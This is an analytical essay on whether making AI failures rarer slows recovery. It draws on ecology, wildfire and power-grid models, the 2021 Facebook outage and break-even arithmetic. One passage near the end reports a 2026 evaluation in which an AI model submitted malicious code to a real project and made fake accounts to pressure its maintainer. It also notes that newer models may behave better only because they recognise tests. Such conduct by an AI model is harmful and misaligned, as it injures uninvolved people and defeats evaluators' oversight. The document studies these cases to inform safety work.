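# Does making AI failures rarer weaken the ability to recover from them?

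## What is being traded, and how to calculate it

Most safety work on artificial intelligence (AI) tries to make failures less frequent. Developers test models before release, limit who can use them and watch for misuse. Other work assumes that some failures will happen anyway, and prepares people to stop the harm and restore what they lost. Policy documents usually present the two as layers of one defence. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, added societal resilience to its three earlier pillars (risk assessment, development and control), citing growing numbers of misuse and malfunction incidents as evidence that prevention alone is insufficient.

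Some measures that make failures rarer could also make the remaining failures slower or harder to repair. These may include tight control over a system, reliance on one well-tested model, and deployment through a few providers. If repairs become slow or difficult enough, a society can suffer more total harm even though it has fewer failures. Whether this happens depends on the measure and on numbers that people often leave out when they propose it.

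### A case from 2021

On October 4, 2021, Facebook's services went offline worldwide. The failure did not involve AI, but the company described it in unusual detail. According to Facebook (2021), someone doing routine maintenance issued a command to assess spare capacity on the backbone, the private network that links the company's data centers. The command disconnected all the data centers. An audit tool should have blocked it, but a bug in the tool let it through.

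Another safeguard then spread the damage. Other computers use Facebook's name servers to find its sites. These servers withdraw their routes from the internet when they lose contact with the data centers, because lost contact normally indicates a bad connection. This time the servers at every location lost contact at once and withdrew their routes. They still worked, but nobody outside could reach them.

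Repair was slow partly because of security. Remote access was down and many internal diagnostic tools had broken, so Facebook sent engineers to the data centers. It had designed the buildings to keep intruders out and the routers to be hard to modify, even with physical access. The engineers needed extra time to activate the secure access procedures before they could start. The company's head of infrastructure judged that much better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from an event that should be rare.

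The restart went better. Power use at individual data centers had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged equipment or caused new crashes. Facebook had long run "storm" drills, in which engineers deliberately take a service, data center or whole region offline, and this practice helped them bring the load back gradually.

Facebook published no figures for the break-ins the hardening stopped or the hours it added to the outage, so an outsider cannot tell whether the hardening was worth it. Judging that would also require a clear idea of what to count.

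### Failure, prevention and recovery

A *failure* is an event in which an AI system, or a service that depends on one, causes harm or stops working. *Prevention* is anything that makes failures less frequent. *Recovery* means stopping the harm from a failure and restoring what people lost, by repair or substitutes. *Recovery time* runs from the start of the failure until the affected function works again.

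Recovery time ends when the function is restored, though the broken system may stay down for longer. If a hospital's AI scheduler is down for a week but the staff have a working paper schedule within an hour, the recovery time for scheduling is one hour. Recovery time also includes the time before anyone notices the failure, which matters for AI services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that people, rather than automatic monitors, detected 38.3% of generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in other cloud services. The generative-AI incidents also took longer to mitigate, averaging 1.12 time units compared with 0.65.

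*Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) defines failure more broadly, as any deviation from expected performance, which includes many harmless events. It also places reliability engineering before deployment and resilience engineering after it. This division does not match the one between prevention and recovery, because a team can build a backup for recovery before deployment or add a misuse filter for prevention afterward.

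*Resilience* is the hardest of these words to define. Here it means the capacity to take a shock and keep or regain essential functions. In *The Rise of Resilience*, Boin, Comfort and Demchak (2010) describe uses ranging from the ability to prevent something bad to the ability to recover from it. They chose a wide definition that covers adapting in advance as well as recovering. This suits a book about crisis management in general, but it makes it hard to state the question of whether prevention weakens resilience, because resilience would already include prevention.

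### Where the idea of a conflict comes from

The suspicion that a steadier system is not always more likely to survive predates the debate on AI. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) separated two properties that ecologists had tended to treat as one. He defined *stability* as the ability of a system to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance; the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. He defined *resilience* as the ability to absorb changes and persist with the same basic relationships among the system's parts.

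Holling's main example is the spruce budworm, a forest insect in eastern Canada. Between outbreaks the budworm is very rare, and balsam fir crowds out spruce and birch. When mature fir and a run of dry years coincide, the budworm escapes its predators' control and destroys much of the fir. Spruce and birch then have room to grow, young fir grows back, and the cycle starts again. The forest is therefore unstable, and this instability keeps all of these species in it.

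Stability and resilience can be pictured roughly with a ball in a bowl. Stability is how quickly the ball rolls back to the bottom after a push. Resilience is how hard a push it takes to send the ball over the rim, after which it settles somewhere else. Holling cites a small crater lake in Italy whose productivity stayed low while the land around it changed from steppe to grassland to forest. When the Romans built the Via Cassia in about 171 BC, the drainage changed slightly and the lake quickly shifted to a nutrient-rich state.

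In Holling's terms, recovery time measures stability, although engineers commonly treat it as a measure of resilience. A service that recovers quickly from ordinary faults may still be easy to push into a state it can't recover from. Holling warned that managing for stability might conflict with managing for resilience. For example, managing a fishery for a constant maximum yield could conceivably make extinction more likely. The evidence for this in the 1973 paper is suggestive at best. Thirty years of Canadian insect data showed that populations in harsh climates fluctuated widely and absorbed extremes well, while populations in mild climates were steadier and absorbed them badly. Because this compares places with different histories, it doesn't show what happens when a manager makes one place steadier. Fluctuations also cause losses even when the system persists. The budworm forest survives,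 but most of its mature fir dies, and in a society the equivalent losses would fall on people.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky treated the contrast as a policy choice. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, distinguishes *anticipation*, which tries to remove dangers before they do damage, from *resilience*, the capacity to overcome difficulties after they occur. It calls for a balance, since relying on resilience alone would overload the ability to respond. *Searching for Safety* (Wildavsky, 1988) goes further and argues that resilience is usually the better strategy, though society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

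As Short (1990) summarizes the exception in Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety*, in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, anticipation is preferable when people can predict what will change and also know what to do about it. If either condition fails, Wildavsky recommends more resilience and less anticipation, because the preventive measure may do more harm than good. Katzman (1988), in a review of the book, compares anticipation and resilience to the insurers' distinction between loss prevention and loss protection. He would use prevention for familiar technologies without catastrophic consequences and a general capacity to respond for unfamiliar ones.

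Short argued that Wildavsky took this too far. Better health is partly due to extensive public monitoring, which governments set up in anticipation of harm. And a strategy of trial and error means adding up benefits and harms across society with little attention to who is harmed by the errors. Ale, Hartford and Slater (2019), in *Variability*, add that learning from an error requires the error to happen first. A society that can rebuild a collapsed highway bridge is in that sense resilient to bridge collapses, but that doesn't mean it should accept a significant chance of one.

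AI fits Wildavsky's scheme awkwardly. Many of its failures are hard to predict, which favors resilience. But resilience by trial and error depends on repeated attempts, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that building resilient systems benefits from iteration but offers few opportunities for it.

Current AI policy mostly uses a finer division. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 experts, defines societal resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. The table below lists the report's examples for cyberattacks, and its last column relates each of these four functions to the quantities in the next part.

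| Function | Meaning | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist | Reduce the likelihood or severity of a shock beforehand | Multi-factor authentication | Mainly failures per year |
| Absorb | Keep critical functions going during the shock | Isolating infected systems while backups run | Harm per failure |
| Recover | Restore normal function afterwards | Restoring data from offline backups | Recovery time, and so harm per failure |
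| Adapt | Reduce vulnerability to future shocks | Incident reporting | Either, for later failures |

"Resist" overlaps with prevention, so a program can score well on resilience in this sense while doing nothing for recovery. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon, Larter and colleagues, 2025) uses a term closer to recovery, "coping capacity", for the resources and systems that let a society absorb, respond to and recover from a shock in its immediate aftermath. Lasting changes fall under a separate term, adaptive capacity.

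### The basic sum

The simplest way to compare two situations is to calculate the harm in an average year:

**yearly harm = failures per year × harm per failure**

Prevention reduces how often failures happen, while recovery reduces the harm each one does. A measure that makes failures rarer can still increase total harm if it makes each failure harmful enough to outweigh the drop in frequency.

Suppose a service fails once a year and each failure lasts two days, so it loses two days a year. Its operator then introduces a measure that reduces failures to one every four years, but each now lasts 12 days. Failures have fallen by 75%, but the service now loses an average of 12 ÷ 4 = 3 days a year, 50% more than before.

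Engineers express the same comparison as availability, the share of time during which a system works:

**availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + mean recovery time)**

Mean time between failures here counts only working time, from the end of one repair to the start of the next failure. Before the measure, the service runs for 363 days and is down for two, so its availability is 363 ÷ 365, or 99.45%. Afterwards it runs for 1,448 of 1,460 days, an availability of 99.18%. The drop looks small, which is one reason to convert availability back into days.

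Both calculations count every day of an outage as equally bad, which is often wrong. A hospital can postpone operations for a day with little consequence, but after two weeks patients may be in danger. If harm grows with the square of duration, the original situation causes 2² = 4 units of harm a year and the new one causes 12² ÷ 4 = 36, so the measure multiplies the yearly harm by nine. By contrast, a leak of private records does nearly all of its damage at once, so a slower repair adds little harm.

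The break-even condition follows directly. If a measure reduces the frequency of failures by a fraction *p*, it lowers yearly harm only as long as

**new harm per failure ÷ old harm per failure < 1 ÷ (1 − *p*)**

If failures become 75% rarer, total harm still falls as long as harm per failure grows less than fourfold. In the example, if harm is proportional to duration, the service would have been better off even if outages had lengthened from two days to almost eight. If harm grows with the square of duration, outages could only have lengthened to almost four days.

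| Fall in the number of failures | Break-even growth in recovery time, harm proportional to duration | Break-even growth in recovery time, harm growing with its square |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.2 times |

Recent outage data come close to this break-even point. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, covers January 2025 to October 2026. Among disruptions that affected developers and lasted between 60 minutes and 24 hours, it lists 303 for Anthropic, totaling 838.2 hours, and 175 for OpenAI, totaling 887.0 hours. OpenAI had 42% fewer disruptions, so the two totals would have been equal if its disruptions had lasted 1.73 times as long as Anthropic's on average. They lasted 1.83 times as long, about 5.1 hours against 2.8, so OpenAI lost slightly more time overall. This comparison only illustrates the arithmetic, because the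 companies run different services and the counts are not evidence that having fewer disruptions made OpenAI slower to fix them.

Three complications come up in practice.

- Averages can mislead when harm grows faster than duration. Four outages of two days each have a mean duration of two days, and so do three outages of one day plus one of five. Under the square rule the first set costs 16 units and the second 28. An operator who reports only the mean recovery time hides this difference.
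- A measure may prevent one kind of failure and slow the repair of another. One then has to do the sum for each kind and add the results. Facebook's hardening reduced break-ins and lengthened an outage caused by a mistake. If, to invent some numbers, it adds three hours to such an outage and one occurs every five years, the cost is 36 minutes a year, and preventing even a small amount of harm from break-ins would justify it. If mistakes of this kind happened every month, the cost would be 36 hours a year.
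- The benefit shows up sooner than the cost. Fewer failures appear in the record within a few years, while a longer recovery time appears only when the next failure arrives. An operator can learn about it earlier through drills.

For AI, the inputs are mostly guesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little concrete evidence on how well resilience measures work in AI, and systematic data on the severity of AI harms remain limited for most risks. The break-even condition is still useful because it replaces a vague worry with a specific question, such as whether a measure could plausibly make the remaining failures four or ten times as harmful.

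### Does the measure cause the damage, or only take the money?

Prevention can trade off against recovery in two ways. In a *causal* trade-off, the preventive measure itself makes recovery harder, as Facebook's locked buildings and hardened routers did. In a *budget* trade-off, the measure does not itself hinder recovery, but it uses money, staff or attention that could have gone to recovery.

In his letter, Wildavsky argues that guarding against every conceivable risk makes an unexpected event more likely to be catastrophic, because the response has become concentrated, because large organizations promote a uniform response that is likely to be late and wrong, and because they have given up resources that resilience required. Only the last reason is about budgets. He supports all three with reasoning but gives no data.

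One can tell the two apart by asking whether recovery would be as fast as before if the repair team got back the money spent on the measure. If so, the trade-off was about money, and more funding solves it. If not, the measure itself slows recovery, and someone has to redesign it or accept the slower recovery. Real cases can be mixed. Facebook could spend money on a faster emergency entry procedure, but any such procedure might also help an intruder.

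Spending figures suggest that AI resilience is neglected, but they don't show that prevention took its funding. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes AI safety discourse as concentrated almost entirely on prevention and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls known spending on resilience small. It lists up to £4 million in grants from the UK AI Security Institute and a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI, against $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. It also lists a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation to a group of causes that includes AI resilience. The $33.9 billion is investment in the whole industry, so it doesn't show how much went to prevention. Ale and colleagues worry about the opposite effect, that confidence in people's ability to cope will reduce the emphasis on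 prevention.

Besides a trade-off, there may be *no connection* between prevention and recovery. For example, companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA make an AI-assisted biological attack less likely without changing the stockpile of vaccines for treating its victims. In that case, fewer failures are simply an improvement. There may also be *mutual support*, where one investment helps both prevention and recovery. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) analyzes 156 serious incidents in systems that run large language models to identify investments that reduce both the frequency and duration of incidents. Preparing for recovery can also make a preventive tool easier to use. Emergency shutdowns of infrastructure cause harm of their own, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out, and operators will probably hesitate less to order one if the public can manage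 without the service for a while.

Which answer applies can differ between two measures that look alike on paper, so one has to examine each measure for the ways in which it could affect recovery:

- whether it stops only the small failures, so that the remaining ones are worse on average;
- whether a good record leads people to use up the reserves and spare capacity that would absorb a failure;
- whether many systems would fail together and leave no substitute;
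- what central control does to repair, which is part of the argument over nonproliferation (policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI);
- whether safeguards block the people doing the repair;
- whether people can still do the work without the AI;
- whether some of the failures allow no recovery at all, in which case there is no recovery time to shorten and only prevention helps.

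## Check whether only the small failures are being stopped

Mild failures are usually the easiest to prevent because they are common enough for people to know well and weak enough for a simple measure to stop. When a measure stops mostly these, the average recorded failure becomes more severe. This increase doesn't prove that prevention has backfired, because it has two possible explanations, which lead to opposite advice.

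*Suppression bias* means the remaining failures are more severe on average only because prevention removed the mild ones. In the *suppression paradox*, preventing failures now causes worse ones later, as when putting out forest fires lets unburnt fuel build up and feed larger fires.

Suppose an AI service has 100 failures a year. Of these, 95 do one unit of harm each and five do 100 units each, for a total of 595. A new filter stops 90 of the mild failures and one of the severe ones. The nine that remain do 405 units of harm. The average failure is now 7.6 times as harmful as before (45 units instead of 5.95), but total harm has fallen by about a third. The rise in the average is pure suppression bias. A measure that removes some failures and leaves the rest unchanged cannot increase total harm, however much it raises the average.

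Now suppose the filter also makes the four remaining severe failures worse, at 150 units each. The total becomes 605, slightly more than without the filter, which would be a suppression paradox. The two cases differ in whether severe failures become more numerous or more harmful than they would have been without the measure.

### The pathology of command and control

The best-known argument that making failures rarer weakens the ability to recover comes from natural resource management. *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management* (Holling and Meffe, 1996) describes a "pathology" in which managers reduce the natural variation in an ecosystem and the ecosystem loses resilience in Holling's sense (the ability to absorb changes and persist).

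Cox (2016), in *The pathology of command and control*, combined their argument with two similar ones into a causal chain. Managers treat a complex system as simple and choose one or two outputs to maximize. They then use machinery and other capital to force the system to fit this simple picture, which suppresses functions the picture leaves out and makes the system more vulnerable to disturbance. When trouble appears, they apply more of the same control, which treats the symptoms and leaves the cause in place.

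According to Holling and Meffe, the institutions change too. Early success can lead an agency to drop research and monitoring and concentrate on efficient control. Society comes to depend on that control and demands more of it, while nobody pays attention to the underlying ecological change. Holling and Meffe's remedy, which they call a "Golden Rule", is for managers to keep the critical types and ranges of natural variation.

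This theory is easy to apply too widely. Cox uses "command and control" to mean a problematically large degree of central control, so the claim that it causes problems is almost true by definition. He also accepts that parts of the pathology are sometimes unavoidable or even desirable. The individual cases are therefore more informative than the general theory, and some support it better than others.

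One of them is the trout fishery of Lake Michigan. As Holling describes it, the catch stayed at around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940, rose for four years and then collapsed. By the 1950s the trout were nearly extinct. The likely trigger was the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that had spread through the Great Lakes after the Welland Canal was built. There were still very few lampreys, but heavy fishing had left the trout unable to withstand even a small extra loss. In Lake Erie the herring crashed in the early 1920s and did not come back when fishing eased. Decades of good catches had given no obvious warning. These fisheries show that a steady record can hide a growing weakness, but since nobody was preventing small failures in them, they aren't evidence that doing so causes large ones.

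A less famous example from Holling comes closer. On some cattle ranges in the western United States, grazing and fire prevention allowed shrubs and trees such as mesquite to replace grass. A 17-year experiment found that once the trees were big and dense enough to take most of the water, removing the cattle did not bring the grass back. Preventing fires contributed to this hard-to-reverse change, though it is unclear how much grazing contributed.

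Spruce budworm control in New Brunswick fits this pattern best. In an unmanaged forest, an outbreak ends when the insects have killed so many trees that their own numbers collapse. In 1951, the province began a large insecticide program to keep the trees alive. Holling, Dantzig and colleagues (1975), in *A Case Study of Forest Ecosystem/Pest Management*, report that the spraying kept tree deaths low but also kept the forest on the verge of an outbreak over a much larger area than before. Because the trees it saved were the budworm's food, the province could no longer easily stop spraying, and a change in costs, regulations or the insect's behavior might have set off an outbreak.

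Holling and colleagues described a vulnerability that had not yet led to disaster. The saved timber also benefited a province that depended on forestry. They advised putting less weight on making failure unlikely and more on limiting the damage from failures that will happen anyway.

The same ecology can also be a reason for more prevention, because an outbreak starts only once there are too many budworms for their predators to control. When an outbreak in Quebec approached New Brunswick in 2014, researchers, governments and industry formed a partnership to test whether spraying small hotspots early could keep the population below that threshold. If early spraying works, it avoids the need to spend years suppressing a full outbreak.

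Holling admitted in 1973 that his examples were a biased sample. Few cases had long records, and some heavily disturbed ecosystems had recovered completely.

### Five million simulated fires

Wildfire is a better case for separating selection from accumulation, because fire services suppress so many fires and keep records of the large ones. The US Forest Service stops about 99% of fires before they reach 300 acres (121 hectares), according to the Northern Rockies Fire Science Network's *Fire suppression biases fires to be more extreme* (2026). To find out how this changes the remaining fires, researchers would need similar landscapes where nobody fights fires, but almost none exist. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues used a simulation instead in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (2024).

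Each simulated fire started on a random day in a 150-day season and had its own sequence of wind and moisture. The researchers ran every fire under five policies, so runs of the same fire differed only in how crews fought it. One policy was to do nothing. Three were "regressive", meaning they suppressed weak fires more heavily than intense ones, as fire services generally do. Crews reached the fire within an hour under the strictest of these, maximum suppression, and took two or four hours under the others. The fifth policy, "progressive" suppression, was heavier on intense fires than on weak ones. The researchers repeated the runs at 25 levels of dryness and again at 25 levels of fuel, with five million fires in each series.

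Under maximum suppression, the largest 1% of fires made up 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% with no suppression. The share of each fire that burned at high severity more than doubled on average. Mean severity rose by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 3, as much as 102 years of drying from climate change would have raised it without suppression.

Total burned area nevertheless fell. In this model no fire affects any later fire, so suppression never causes fuel to build up. The title is correct that suppression makes wildfires more severe, in the sense that the average fire is worse, but that effect comes entirely from suppression bias. Kreider and colleagues note that leaving out the paradox may make their estimate of suppression's overall effect too low.

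In the United States, 1% of fires account for 98% of the burned area. That imbalance alone can't prove the paradox, in which decades of suppression create huge fires, because the simulation produces nearly the same imbalance with no accumulation.

Growth rates also need careful interpretation. As the simulated climate became drier, burned area doubled every 14 years under maximum suppression and every 39 years under no suppression. But the faster growth starts from a much smaller base. An increase from 10 hectares to 20 is a doubling, yet a 50% increase from 100 hectares to 150 adds five times as much burned land. Faster relative growth still makes it harder for people to adapt, because they get used to a certain amount of fire and have to keep readjusting.

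| | Suppression bias | Suppression paradox |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Prevention stops mild failures more often than severe ones | Something that feeds failures builds up while prevention holds them off |
| Timing | Immediate | Delayed |
| Average harm per failure | Rises | Rises |
| Severe failures, compared with no prevention | As many or fewer | More of them, or worse ones |
| Total harm | Falls | Can rise |
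| Sensible response | Keep the measure and prepare recovery for severe failures | Reduce the build-up safely, or change the measure |

### Stopping the severe failures first

Suppression bias is still a reason to check where the effort goes. Kreider and colleagues borrowed the terms "regressive" and "progressive" from taxation, where a progressive tax takes a larger share of larger incomes. Under their progressive policy, crews left new fires alone at first, then worked hardest on the more intense ones, except those too intense for any crew to affect. The share that burned at high severity was 15% to 17% smaller than with no suppression, and burned area doubled only every 44 years as the climate dried.

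Letting weak fires burn is hard in practice. It may be unsafe near houses, and it would mean more frequent light smoke. The public also expects agencies to put out every fire. Even so, just relaxing suppression from maximum to moderate reduced the bias considerably in the simulation.

For AI, *progressive prevention* would mean working first on the most harmful preventable failures. It wouldn't require letting mild failures happen. A mild forest fire is useful because it burns fuel, but a customer-service chatbot quoting the wrong refund policy is useful only if somebody learns from it.

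In the earlier example, five mild and four severe failures remained after the filter. Stopping all five mild ones would prevent five units of harm, while stopping two of the severe ones would prevent 200. A developer that announces a 90% fall in incidents should therefore also say how many severe incidents it stopped.

### Does the fuel really build up?

Even for wildfire, the evidence for the suppression paradox depends on the vegetation and is strongest in forests where a lack of fuel normally keeps fires mild. Steel, Safford and Viers (2015), in *The fire frequency-severity relationship and the legacy of fire suppression in California forests*, studied five forest types and found that in some, such as yellow pine and mixed conifer, fires tended to burn a larger share of the forest at high severity the longer it had been since the last fire. This relationship is still in dispute. *Is Wildfire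 Suppression in Giant Sequoia Groves a Problem, a Solution, or Neither?* reports no such relationship in sequoia groves and cites earlier research that mostly found either none or the opposite one.

California's shrublands are a clearer exception. Hot, dry winds drive the largest fires there and can carry them through young and old vegetation alike. Keeley, Fotheringham and Morais (1999), in *Reexamining fire suppression impacts on brushland fire regimes*, found that large fires did not depend on old fuel. They suggested that suppression had offset the extra fires started by a growing population. *Large, high-intensity fire events in Southern California shrublands* (2009) uses more than 100 newspaper reports from the 19th century to show that large, intense fires happened there before modern suppression began. According to *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect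 Wildfire Regimes* (Brotons, Aquilué and colleagues, 2013), Moritz also found that suppression had changed small fires more than large ones and did not cause large fires in the long run.

Brotons and colleagues studied Catalonia, in northeastern Spain, where firefighters began systematically analyzing fire behavior around 2000. About 43,000 hectares burned there from 2000 to 2010. The team ran a landscape model 100 times for the same years without suppression, and more land burned in every run. In simulations of the next 20 years, strong suppression cut burned area by up to 89%. Large fires' share of the burned area also fell, from 82–85% to 68–73%, the reverse of suppression bias. This is probably because suppression in this model stops a fire wherever it spreads slowly enough, including at the edges of large fires, while the crews in the American simulation put out many fires at the start.

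A later study with the same model gives the paradox more support. *Using Unplanned Fires to Help Suppressing Future Large Fires in Mediterranean Forests* (Regos, Aquilué and colleagues, 2014) simulated the effect over 50 years of letting more fires burn in years of mild weather. Recently burned land has little fuel, so crews can use it to stop a later fire. When about 6,500 hectares burned in each mild year, as in the past, crews used these patches to save 18–22% of the land that would otherwise have burned in bad years. When 52,000 hectares burned in each mild year, they saved 29–50%. Strong suppression in mild years made bad years worse, but correcting this took eight times as much burning in those mild years.

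A paradox can be real and still not justify accepting more small failures. That depends on how many small failures it takes to prevent a large one. Regos and colleagues cite Australian research in which sparing one hectare from wildfire took three or four hectares of deliberate burning, though in tropical savannas the ratio was one to one. At three or four to one, deliberate burning reduces total harm only if wildfire does more than three or four times as much harm per hectare as deliberate fire. That is often plausible for forests, but anyone who proposes to tolerate small failures elsewhere should provide a similar estimate.

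Long-term monitoring of the effects of fire suppression is still rare, and the review *Novel wildfire regimes under climate change and human activity* describes those effects as undetermined. The existing studies do suggest that preventing small failures makes large ones worse only if something builds up as a result and the amount of it determines how bad the large failures are. Fuel also builds up in shrubland, but on the worst days wind affects the severity of a fire more than fuel does.

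### What small AI failures teach

Suppression bias probably affects AI already. Developers fix the failures that show up often in their tests, so the failures that reach the public are more likely to be ones nobody thought to test for. It is harder to say what in AI would correspond to the fuel that builds up when small fires are put out.

Preventing small failures might leave developers unaware of flaws in the system. A flaw that a small failure would have revealed can stay in place while people give the system more powerful tools and more important work. Training can also remove the visible sign of a flaw without fixing the flaw itself. So the question is whether small failures teach developers anything that prevents large ones.

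Small failures can help prevent a large one only if they have the same cause, and if someone notices them, traces that cause and removes it before the large failure happens.

*Iterative deployment* relies on this kind of learning. A developer releases AI systems in small steps, each slightly more capable or open to more people, and corrects the failures from one step before taking the next. The argument for it is that no laboratory can reproduce the variety of real use. If each system is only a little stronger than the last, its failures should be only a little worse than those people already know how to handle. A developer that works in private for years and then releases a much stronger system faces all the unexpected failures at once.

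*Adaptive Management, a Personal History* (Holling and Sundstrom, 2015) describes a similar approach in ecology called *adaptive management*, in which managers treat each policy partly as an experiment and design the experiments to be "safe to fail". In New Brunswick this led to new experiments and better monitoring of the forest. In the Florida Everglades it failed. Four levels of government shared responsibility, no leader could survive the politics, and the experiments never became part of management. Holling and Sundstrom add that it is always possible to start monitoring but difficult to keep it going. An AI developer racing competitors could have the same difficulty, and might release its next model before understanding the last one's failures.

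Critics of iterative deployment reply that large failures may differ in kind. Some harms require an ability that weaker systems lack, so there is no mild version to learn from. Budworm numbers, for example, can grow more than ten-thousandfold in three or four years, and someone who had watched the insect only in the quiet decades would have had little idea what an outbreak looks like. A capable AI system might also behave well while people can still correct it and badly when they no longer can, in which case a record of small failures would be misleading. And if the large failure allows no recovery, people could not use what they learned from it.

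Each side is probably right about different failures. Wrong answers, leaked records and faulty code range from minor to severe, and the minor cases usually have the same causes as the severe ones. If a failure appears only once a model reaches some level of ability, waiting for mild cases in public use won't help, and developers need to trigger it in controlled tests.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, learned a lot from one such test, although the test turned out to be less controlled than it should have been. In July 2026, the institute was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a different evaluation. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 submitted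 malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the rate of attacks, which suggests that the model had not attacked simply because it mistook the target for part of the exercise. When the testers asked it separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful. Giving it better information about its target would therefore not have fixed the problem. Developers can learn this from a failure that apparently hurt nobody, and they can repeat the test on later models.

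Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also stated more often that they were in a test. Their training may have made them less willing to attack. They may also be holding back because they recognize the test, in which case the risk outside tests could be unchanged. Both could be true, and the lower attack rate doesn't show how much each contributes. Comparing runs where a model mentions a test with runs where it doesn't would help a little, although a model can recognize a test without saying so. It is also unclear whether the incident led to any of the improvement, since developers change many things between models.

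This case shows how monitoring can lose its value even if no one cuts it, because a clean test record gives the developer less information as models get better at recognizing tests. It isn't evidence of a suppression paradox, since nothing suggests that preventing earlier failures made this one worse.

### Signs that risk is building up unseen

A drop in the number of failures doesn't show whether AI risk is accumulating, because the number falls both when developers remove the causes and when they only suppress the failures. A more direct method is to switch off a safeguard in a sealed test environment and count the failures it was preventing. The July incident shows that the environment really has to be sealed. If successive models do more and more harm without the safeguard while the failure rate with it stays flat, safety depends increasingly on the safeguard never lapsing, much as New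 Brunswick's forest depended on the spraying. If successive models do less harm even without the safeguard, developers are removing causes.

Other evidence would come from ordinary use:

- Severe failures and near misses become more common relative to the amount of use, while mild ones become rarer. If the rate of severe failures merely stays level, suppression bias is enough to explain the record.
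- Investigators find that the flaws behind new failures are older and have spread to more systems than the flaws they used to find. This is the nearest thing AI has to a measurement of unburnt fuel.
- The same cause keeps coming back in a different form after developers have supposedly fixed it.
- Models behave noticeably worse in real use than in tests, and the gap grows from one model to the next.

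All of these require someone to keep monitoring even after the record has become good, which is when Holling and Meffe would expect an agency to cut its monitoring budget.

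## Check whether a good record uses up the spare margin

People who cut monitoring after a few good years may also use up the *spare margin*, meaning the unused capacity, reserves or time that would absorb a failure. As failures become rarer, people grow more confident and put more load on the system, place more property where a failure would damage it, or stop paying for reserves. This leaves less margin for the next failure. This would be a suppression paradox in which load builds up instead of fuel.

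None of the steps in this chain is certain. People may distrust a system that works well, and load may rise for reasons unrelated to the record. The extra load is also usually valuable, since it is electricity, houses or finished work. Before blaming a safety measure for a thinner margin, an assessor has to estimate how much of the margin would have been used up without the measure.

### A power grid that grows into its limits

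The most detailed model of this process comes from electricity. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, describe OPA, a simulation named after Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Power Systems Engineering Research Center at the University of Wisconsin, and the University of Alaska. Engineers usually study how a blackout spreads through a fixed grid. OPA also simulates how the grid itself changes over many years. A simulated day runs as follows:

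1. Demand rises slightly, at a rate of about 2% a year, with some random variation.
2. Each line has a small chance of failing at random, for example because of a lightning strike.
3. The program adjusts the power stations to meet demand within the limits of the remaining lines, and cuts off customers only if it has to.
4. Any line that reaches its limit during this adjustment may fail too. Its power shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn, so the program repeats steps 3 and 4 until no more lines fail. The demand it could not meet is the size of the blackout.
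5. After a blackout, the program slightly raises the capacity of the lines that took part. It also adds generators when the reserve of generating capacity gets too low.

A strong grid has few blackouts, so it gets few upgrades and demand catches up. The weakened grid then has frequent blackouts, which lead to many upgrades, and the margin grows again. In one run, the load on the average line settled at about 70% of its limit.

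In the OPA model, demand grows at the same rate whether the record is good or bad, and the margin shrinks because upgrades happen only after blackouts. OPA therefore tests what happens when a good record removes the reason to add capacity, not whether it makes people complacent or leads them to use more electricity.

In a simpler model that Dobson and colleagues describe, the risk of a large cascade can rise suddenly as the margin shrinks. The model has 1,000 identical components, and each one that fails adds a little load to all the others. When the average load is 60% of the limit, large cascades are very unlikely. At 80%, cascades of many sizes occur. At 90%, there is a 14% chance that nothing fails and an 80% chance that all 1,000 components fail.

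Real blackouts also come in a wide range of sizes. In data from North America, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China, the probability of a blackout falls with its size roughly as a power law:

**probability density ∝ size<sup>−a</sup>**

If harm is proportional to size, blackouts between size *S* and twice that size contribute harm proportional to *S*<sup>2−a</sup>. With *a* = 2, every doubling of size contributes the same amount. With *a* = 1.6, the estimate for Sweden and New Zealand, each doubling contributes about 32% more than the one before, up to the largest blackout the grid can have. Most of the harm then comes from large blackouts, so a modest increase in them can cancel the benefit of preventing many small ones.

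### What happened when small blackouts stopped

Dobson and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 118 nodes. The program stopped overloaded lines from failing whenever fewer than ten were overloaded, as if the operators had become better at handling minor trouble. Small blackouts became rarer, but once the grid had settled into its new equilibrium, large ones were more frequent than before. This is probably because small blackouts had been prompting upgrades. With fewer upgrades, demand used up the spare margin until ten or more lines were overloaded at once, and the safeguard no longer applied.

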